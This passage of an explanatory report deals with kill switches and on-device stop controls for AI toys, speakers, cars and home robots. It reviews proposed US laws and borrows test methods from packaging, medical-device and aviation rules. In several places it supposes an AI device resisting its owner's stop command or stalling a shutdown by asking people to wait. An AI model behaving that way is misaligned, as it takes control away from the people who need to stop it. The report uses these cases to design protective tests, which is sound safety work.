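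OpenAI described the safeguards for its most advanced models in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company can halt a model's output in its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is fast for a large computing system, but a robot walking at 0.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in that time, and an assistant that places an order every two seconds could place 17. The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. Because the figure covers only research workloads, a family can't use it to judge how soon a company could stop the model behind their toy.

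### The kill switch proposals

Several American proposals would require a shutdown switch on the company's side. The *AI Kill Switch Act* is the most detailed. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems that needed more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act after a "covered incident", such as unintended behavior by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could face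 penalties of up to $20 million a day.

A toy that frightens one child or a robot that breaks one person's arm falls far below those thresholds. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction also counts as a covered incident, so a robot that resisted its owner's stop command might conceivably qualify. Even then, the company would have 15 days to report it. Hall reported in mid-September that the bill was still in committee.

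Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul did so, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". The bill could still go through committee in the ordinary way.

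On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues count the order among recent proposals to require one.

None of this gives a person standing beside a device a button to stop it. The House bill has no rule on where a control should be, how hard it should be to press or how soon the device must respond. A company can also comply fully and still leave the device dangerous. If it stops the remote model while a robot is lifting a saucepan, the robot's own controller determines what happens to the saucepan. The company may be unable to stop a model that runs entirely inside the device, because it has no server to turn off.

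A household can't count on the company to act for it either. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", but that the incentives are against using one. Shutting down a system costs the company money and gives its competitors an advantage, so a company is unlikely to do it over one bad conversation in a household.

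### When somebody else turns it off

A remote switch also creates a new risk, because people who have never seen a device can disable it. A shutdown is an emergency for someone who can't use their hands and relies on an assistant to open the front door, turn up the heating and phone for help.

The US government has already turned off widely used models. A press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes how the Department of Commerce used an export law to temporarily shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. The shutdown had nothing to do with household devices, but a door-opening assistant built on one of those models would have stopped working unless its maker had a substitute ready.

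The company can also go bankrupt, end a product or suspend an account over an unpaid bill. An intruder who gains control of the shutdown channel could turn off every device of the same model, and a former partner who still has the password could turn off a single device. Ordinary faults also cause outages. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year, and someone who relies on the device could fall during that time.

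The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses these dangers. Homeland Security would have to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, which is unlikely to include the front door of a private home. After an order, the company would have to notify users as far as practicable. China's measures require providers to notify users before ending a service, or to announce the end promptly if advance notice is impossible. A family would have time to find another assistant only if the notice arrived before the old one stopped working.

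Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is a collection of measures, including ones that "safely degrade" a system. On a home device, this could mean that open-ended conversation and shopping stop when the remote model is lost, but a small local program can still unlock the door, work the lights and call a chosen number. The program needs only a short list of fixed commands, not a language model. Its maker can test it by disconnecting the network and trying each command.

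ISO's rule on resetting should also apply to the company, so that no remote command can undo a stop someone made at the device. A remote stop should signal the robot's own controller to bring the robot to a safe state, because people in a distant office can't see whether it is supporting someone.

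## How a standard could state and test the requirement

A replacement for "quickly accessible" that a laboratory can test must specify the hazard, the safe state, the people who may need to stop the device, the time they have, the share of them who must succeed, and the faults under which the control must still work.

### What the clause has to specify

The standard should describe each hazard as an event a laboratory can stage, such as "the robot walks into someone sitting at a table", because a laboratory can't test a general claim like "the robot is dangerous". Most devices have several hazards with different deadlines, so each hazard needs its own entry.

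The tester stops the stopwatch when the robot reaches its safe state. The robot has to be at a standstill if the hazard is a collision, and kneeling or otherwise unable to topple if the hazard is a fall, which takes longer. If the standard didn't define the safe state, a manufacturer could stop timing as soon as someone pressed the switch.

The list of test participants has to include people who did not choose the device, because an owner who has read the manual will do well in almost any test, even one that a babysitter might fail.

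The available time depends on the hazard, not on the control. If a manufacturer could set it to however long people take to reach the button, every device would pass the test. For physical harm, engineers can calculate the available time from speeds and distances. For harmful speech there is no such calculation, so the committee would have to decide how many seconds of it to tolerate.

If a committee sets the required success rate for stopping the device below 100%, it accepts that some people will get hurt, but no test on a limited number of people can show that everyone will succeed. The committee might accept one failure in twenty for a toy that says something crude, but not for a robot that can crush a hand.

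The following sample clause is only an illustration. It comes from no existing standard, and its percentages are open to argument.

A standard could state the requirement this way: "For each hazard, the manufacturer shall state the safe state, the people who may need to stop the device, where they are likely to be, and the available time. A single action on a control on the device shall bring the device to the safe state and keep it there until someone resets the control by hand. At least 95% of each group of people, including first-time visitors, shall be able to do this within the available time. A laboratory shall show this with 95% confidence in unannounced trials and shall report every trial, including failures. The control shall still work when the assistant has crashed or is trying to continue, when the device has no network connection, and after any single fault in the stop circuit.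 If no control can meet the 95% requirement, the manufacturer shall slow, weaken or delay the hazardous action until one can."

The robot in the kitchen example, walking at 0.4 metres per second, could pass the test when the person is within arm's reach of the button but would fail when the person is 3 metres from it. Under paragraph 5, the manufacturer would then have to make the robot slower, keep it further from people or provide a control closer to them.

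### A precedent in medicine bottles

US law has required child-resistant packaging for many medicines and household chemicals since the 1970s. Under the regulation, a package passes if enough older adults can open it and enough small children can't, whatever kind of cap it uses. *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015), a section of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's federal rules, sets out the procedure.

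The adult panel has 100 people aged 50 to 70. Half are 60 or older, and 70% are women. Each person works alone and gets only the printed instructions a customer would get. They have five minutes to open and close the package, and then one minute to open and close an identical one. To succeed, a person must open the package in the first period and both open and properly close it in the second. At least 90 of the 100 must succeed.

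The children are between 42 and 51 months old, and the tester sees them in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school. The tester hands each child a package and says, "Please try to open this for me." After five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how. The tester also tells any children who haven't tried using their teeth that they may. The children then get five more minutes.

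According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten. The test starts with 50 children and adds more, 50 at a time, only if the result is unclear. The table shows how many children may open the package at each stage.

| Children tested so far | First 5 minutes: pass | First 5 minutes: fail | Full 10 minutes: pass | Full 10 minutes: fail |
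|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 | 11 or more | 0–5 | 15 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 | 19 or more | 6–15 | 25 or more |
| 150 | 11–18 | 26 or more | 16–25 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 19–30 | 31 or more | 26–40 | 41 or more |

The limits for 50 children are much stricter than 15% and 20% because a small group can produce a good result by luck. If a fifth of all children could open a package, the chance that five or fewer out of 50 would do so is only about 5%. A clearly good design passes after tests with 50 children, and only doubtful ones need 200.

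Until the 1990s the adult test was easier, with a panel aged 18 to 45 and a single five-minute period. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) explains why it changed. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 232 had replaced a child-resistant cap with an ordinary one, and 59% of those said they did so because the cap was difficult to use. Others left the cap off or moved the contents to another container. Caps that passed the old test left children unprotected because people bypassed them at home. People could likewise bypass a stop control that is awkward to reset or that a cat can set off.

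Industry groups objected that older adults were not "normal adults" under the law. The commission kept them on the test panel but lowered the proposed age range from 60–75 to 50–70. A committee writing a rule for stop controls should expect the same objection, because the choice of panel largely determines which designs pass.

Parts of the packaging test would not suit a stop control. The procedure excludes adults with an obvious disability and discounts anyone who fails the first period and then can't open and close two ordinary packages. That is tolerable for medicine, because a customer who struggles with the cap can ask the pharmacist for a conventional one. Someone caught in a robot's grip has no such alternative, so a stop-control test would have to include people with weak hands and people in wheelchairs. The five-minute learning period would also have to be dropped, because a visitor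 may first use the control in an emergency.

The adult panel is also too small to judge borderline designs reliably. If 90% of all older adults can use a package, it has about a 58% chance of passing, which requires at least 90 successes out of 100. If only 85% can use it, it would still pass about one time in ten. CPSC considered testing up to 400 adults when results were close, but dropped the idea after manufacturers complained about the burden.

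A robot standard could borrow the children's panel, have the children try to reset and restart a stopped robot, and require the same 85% and 80% failure rates. A toddler stopping a robot matters little if the robot stops gently, but a toddler restarting it could injure someone whose hand is in the mechanism.

Anyone may run the packaging test, and CPSC does not approve designs in advance. It recommends testing again when the materials or manufacturing process change, or when complaints come in. For an embedded assistant, software updates should also prompt a new test, unless they change only something unrelated to shutdown, such as the assistant's humor. An update that changes how a robot walks, for example, may lengthen its stopping time.

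### How medical devices handle critical tasks

Makers of infusion pumps and defibrillators also have to show that people can operate their products without causing harm. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), centres on critical tasks, meaning tasks that could seriously harm the patient or user if someone did them wrongly or not at all. Stopping a robot that has hold of someone's arm would meet that definition.

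The international standard, IEC 62366-1, starts from the situation rather than the task. According to the consultancy Johner Institute, which quotes the standard, a use scenario is a specific sequence of tasks that a specific user performs in a specific environment, together with the device's response. A scenario that can lead to a hazardous situation or harm is a "hazard-related use scenario". An example is "a guest alone in the kitchen stops the robot while it is holding a hot pan". "The user presses stop" is too general because it doesn't specify which user or where.

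According to Emergo by UL's *2020 Amendments to IEC 62366* (2020), manufacturers must now define correct use for each such scenario they evaluate, so they can't watch a participant struggle for ten seconds and decide afterwards that it counts as a success. The same amendment removed the requirement for acceptance criteria. The test must instead provide objective evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, which leaves more to judgement than the packaging rule's 90 out of 100.

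For usability testing, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and treats children and adults, or professionals and laypeople, as separate groups. The chapter *What is an appropriate sample size?* notes that other regulators who rely on the international standard don't specify a number.

The figure of 15 comes from an experiment on finding faults in software. Faulkner tested 60 people in 2003 and then drew smaller samples from them. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 added less than two percentage points.

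So a test with 15 participants is meant to find problems with a design. The FDA describes the test as mainly qualitative and does not use it to estimate how often people fail. If three participants can't find a robot's stop button, the tester asks where they looked, and the manufacturer moves the button and tests again. The tester also records close calls, such as a participant reaching for the volume control before finding the stop button.

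These tests don't normally measure success by speed. The FDA does so only where speed matters clinically, as with automated defibrillators. For defibrillators sold to the public, it also recommends giving each test participant a single attempt, because a rescuer gets only one try in a real cardiac arrest. An emergency stop on a home robot is much like a defibrillator, since an untrained person may have to use it once, in a hurry.

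The agency reissued this guidance in August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective reports that the new version has new definitions and a shorter section on documentation but keeps the testing approach. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that, under a companion guidance from May, a device with critical tasks no longer automatically needs test data in its application. Whether the data is needed also depends on how complex the interface is, how it has performed in use, and whether existing safeguards are adequate. Toys could use a similar exemption, because a new test panel for every plush animal with the same slide switch on its back would produce no new information.

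### How many people the test needs

Fifteen people who all succeed make an impressive result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose only 82% of all users could stop the device in time. The chance that 15 people picked at random would all succeed is

0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05

A control that fails nearly one user in five would still produce a perfect score in this test about one time in twenty. A perfect score therefore rules out only success rates below about 82%, with 95% confidence.

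To support a claim of 95%, the laboratory needs enough people that a control with a 95% success rate would seldom get through without a failure. If n people take part, that chance is 0.95ⁿ. It is 5.1% for 58 people and 4.9% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that brings it under 5%. Quality Digest gives the general formula, known as the success run theorem:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence and R is the share of users who must succeed. With both at 0.95, the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59. The rule used earlier for failure-free robot hours gives much the same answer, since 3 divided by 59 is 5.1%, close to the 5% of users who may fail. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that rule for surgical complications.

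The number rises steeply with the standard of proof.

| Share of users who must succeed | Participants needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

A test that permits no failures often rejects good designs. A control that 99% of people can work would pass a test requiring 59 successes out of 59 only about 55% of the time. A larger test can support the same claim while allowing some failures, such as one among 93 people, two among 124 or four among 181. The same control would pass the 181-person test about 96% of the time. The manufacturer has to choose the number of people and the allowed failures before the first trial. If it tests 59 people, sees a failure and then adds another 34, it has had two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

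The 59 people also have to come from one group. If a laboratory tests 50 standing adults and 9 wheelchair users and all of them succeed, the result supports the 95% claim only for the combined group. For wheelchair users alone, nine successes rule out only success rates below about 72%. Testing four groups therefore requires 236 people.

The formula assumes independent trials, and *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) includes this condition in its definition of a success run. Trials are not independent if participants watch each other or talk in the waiting room about where the button is. Even if the trials are independent, 59 members of one tennis club may not represent older people in general well. The packaging rule limits this problem by requiring that no more than 24% of the older adults come from any one site and that no tester handle more than 35% of them.

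A sensible manufacturer would first test with 15 people per group, to find faults cheaply while the design can still change, and then test the finished product with 59 new participants.

### Trials that resemble a real emergency

The best-known timed escape test comes from aviation. Before a large airliner enters service, the manufacturer normally has to show that a full load of passengers and crew can get out in 90 seconds. According to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, a chapter from a 1993 study of aircraft evacuation, the trial takes place in darkness or simulated darkness with no more than half the exits in use, and nobody taking part may have been in another trial in the previous six months. FlightGlobal adds that neither crew nor passengers know beforehand which exits will open.

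A stop-control trial could use the same idea of denying people the convenient conditions.

| Condition | How to stage it | Weakness it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | The participant comes to try the robot's cooking, and the fault occurs partway through | Response times that depend on being ready |
| Hands full | The participant is carrying a tray or a doll the weight of a baby | Controls that need two hands or a fingertip |
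| In the dark | The only light comes from the next room | Unlit or flush buttons |
| First-time visitor | The participant has never seen the device and gets no instructions | Hidden controls and long presses |
| Frozen assistant | The tester halts the main processor | Buttons that software has to read |
| Misbehaving assistant | The device keeps moving and asks the participant to wait | Stops that the assistant can delay, and people's reluctance to interrupt |
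| No network | The tester switches off the router | Stops that pass through a server |

Testing 59 people in each of these seven conditions would take 413 participants per group, because each person can be surprised only once. Testing the device separately from the people would require fewer participants. A mechanical finger can press the button hundreds of times on a test bench while an engineer freezes the processor, disconnects the network or cuts a wire. This gives the stopping time under each fault, and the laboratory can add the longest of these times to each person's response time.

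The test of a misbehaving assistant needs human participants, because what the assistant says may change what they do. Some people will wait to shut down a robot if it calmly tells them it has nearly finished. Every participant should hear the same recording, since a live language model might say different things to different people.

To cover the other conditions, the laboratory could combine the difficult ones by testing 59 first-time visitors in dim light with their hands full. If they pass, people in easier circumstances very probably would too. If they fail, the tester has to interview them afterwards to find out which condition caused the failure.

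The FDA's guidance has several useful rules for such trials. The manufacturer's employees don't take part, and participants don't think aloud, because people don't do that in real use. The instructions are available if users would have them at home, but nobody tells participants to read them. If users would normally get training, some time has to pass between the training and the test so that participants can forget part of it.

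Realistic trials can injure participants. In 12 airliner evacuation demonstrations between 1981 and 1991, 212 of the 3,761 participants (5.6%) were hurt. Robot trials should therefore use a padded machine with limited force, and put a dummy's hand in the gripper. Participants will then be less frightened than in a real emergency, as airliner volunteers are, so the results will look better than they should. A standard could compensate by requiring participants to succeed within, say, two-thirds of the available time. That fraction would be a guess, since no experiment has measured how much time real fear adds.

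Surprise also raises an ethical problem. Participants must consent, but a form that warns of a runaway robot would remove the surprise. The form could instead state that the session may include simulated faults, that the machine can't injure participants and that they may leave at any time. Some will still guess what is coming, so their times will be a little too fast. For children, the laboratory would need a parent's consent and a much gentler fault, such as a toy that won't stop singing.

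### Fixed design or measured performance

A standard could instead prescribe the control itself, such as a red button of a given size, at a given height, in a given kind of circuit. There is a strong case for this, because an inspector with a tape measure and a force gauge can check a robot in minutes, which a small toy company can afford. Airliner demonstrations could cost more than $2 million for wide-body aircraft. A toy test would cost a tiny fraction of that, but the company would still have to pay to find hundreds of suitable strangers. Inspectors' measurements of a button's height will also agree more closely than the results from two panels of 59 people. Visitors would benefit too, because the button would look the same on every robot.

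A single performance trial can also be uninformative. The 1993 study points out that one evacuation provides no estimate of the margin of error, so nobody can tell whether people can reliably evacuate the aircraft quickly or did so by chance.

Supporters of performance tests can reply that inspectors measure the wrong thing. A toy with its off switch under a screwed-down battery cover passes a rule that requires a physical switch, but a test with a panel of babysitters would reveal the problem within an hour. Performance tests also leave room for invention. CPSC gave older adults five minutes to work out an unfamiliar cap before the timed minute so that the test wouldn't exclude new designs. Home robots have no standard shape yet, and a rule that puts the button on the chest makes no sense for a robot that is mostly an arm on a rail.

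Manufacturers can game either approach. They can follow the wording of a fixed design requirement while ignoring its purpose, and they can pass a performance test by picking athletic 70-year-olds or repeating the trial until it succeeds. A control that only 95% of people can work passes the 59-person test about 5% of the time, so a manufacturer who quietly ran the test 14 times would have an even chance of passing at least once. FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), guidance from the US aviation regulator, calls for the manufacturer to find and correct the cause of a failure before trying again, and the regulations require new participants for the repeat.

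The test can also influence how a product is designed. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* warns that an airline's evacuation procedures may fail if they assume one exit of each pair will always be available, as the demonstration permits. A robot maker might likewise design its product to suit the laboratory's kitchen. Varying the room and the fault between tests makes this harder, but also makes the results somewhat less comparable.

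Aviation uses both approaches. Airliners must meet fixed rules on exits as well as the 90-second evacuation limit. The FAA accepts analysis backed by partial tests instead of a full demonstration when earlier trials provide enough data.

A mixture of fixed requirements and performance tests suits stop controls too. The standard should fix the colour, single action and latching, because people rely on them being the same everywhere. It should also require independence from the AI and have this checked by inspecting the circuit, since 59 test presses are very unlikely to expose a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Whether people can stop the device in time should be tested, because it depends on the whole design and can't be specified as a list of dimensions. For low hazards, the standard could list designs that it accepts without a panel test, such as an exposed slide switch on a toy that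 only talks. A manufacturer using any other design would have to run the test.

### Applying the clause to the four devices

In the table, "necessary" means no other kind of control could satisfy the sample clause, and "sufficient" means a reachable hard switch would satisfy it by itself.

| Device | Main hazards | Safe state | Hard switch necessary? | Hard switch sufficient? | What else it needs |
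|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy that only talks | Harmful talk, recording | Silent, with the microphone unpowered | No, but it is the simplest way to pass | Yes, when someone who recognises the danger is close by | A hold-to-run talk button for young children |
| Smart speaker | Recording, unwanted orders | Microphone disconnected, pending orders on hold | No: a latch that software can't change also works | For recording, yes; for orders, no | A delay before orders, and a way to cancel them |
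| Car assistant | Distraction, wrong commands to the car | Assistant silent and cut off from the controls, steering and brakes working | No | No, if it cuts power to the whole car | A separate button that disconnects only the assistant |
| Walking home robot | Collision, crushing, falling | Stationary, in a stable pose, with nobody trapped | No, but an independent way to cut motor power is | No: the robot may fall | A timed controlled stop, limits on speed and force, a way to open the hand |

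Whether the toy passes depends on how long the committee allows harmful speech to continue. With a 15-second limit, the toy passes with the parent who took 12 seconds to reach the switch, but fails with a parent who is upstairs. Paragraph 5 would then give the manufacturer a reason to use the hold-to-run button.

The clause needs an entry for each hazard, as the example of the smart speaker shows. A switch on top can stop the recording of a long conversation in time, but it can't stop an order in time unless the manufacturer delays the order to give the user longer to press it.

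For the car, the hard part is deciding what the control should disconnect. If the assistant only talks and plays music, a button on the steering wheel that cuts its power is enough, and the driver can press it without looking away from the road. If the assistant can also change the car's speed, the button has to disconnect it from the speed controls and leave the driver's pedals and steering working. The laboratory would test this with the car moving on a closed track, because the keyless-ignition cases involved a button that behaved differently when the car was moving.

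The robot is the only one of the four that could fail every part of the clause. Its stop has to work within a second or two, for people of very different heights and strengths, without knocking anyone over. In the kitchen example, responding and stopping took 1.29 seconds with a button within reach, so a robot 0.6 metres away could approach at no more than about 0.46 metres per second. The earlier limit of 0.53 metres per second was higher because it allowed for the robot slowing down as it brakes, which the clause does not. The response times came from people who knew a fault was coming, so the unannounced trial would probably lower the limit further. A manufacturer who wants a faster robot can add automatic stopping, and then test the button against the hazards the sensors miss.
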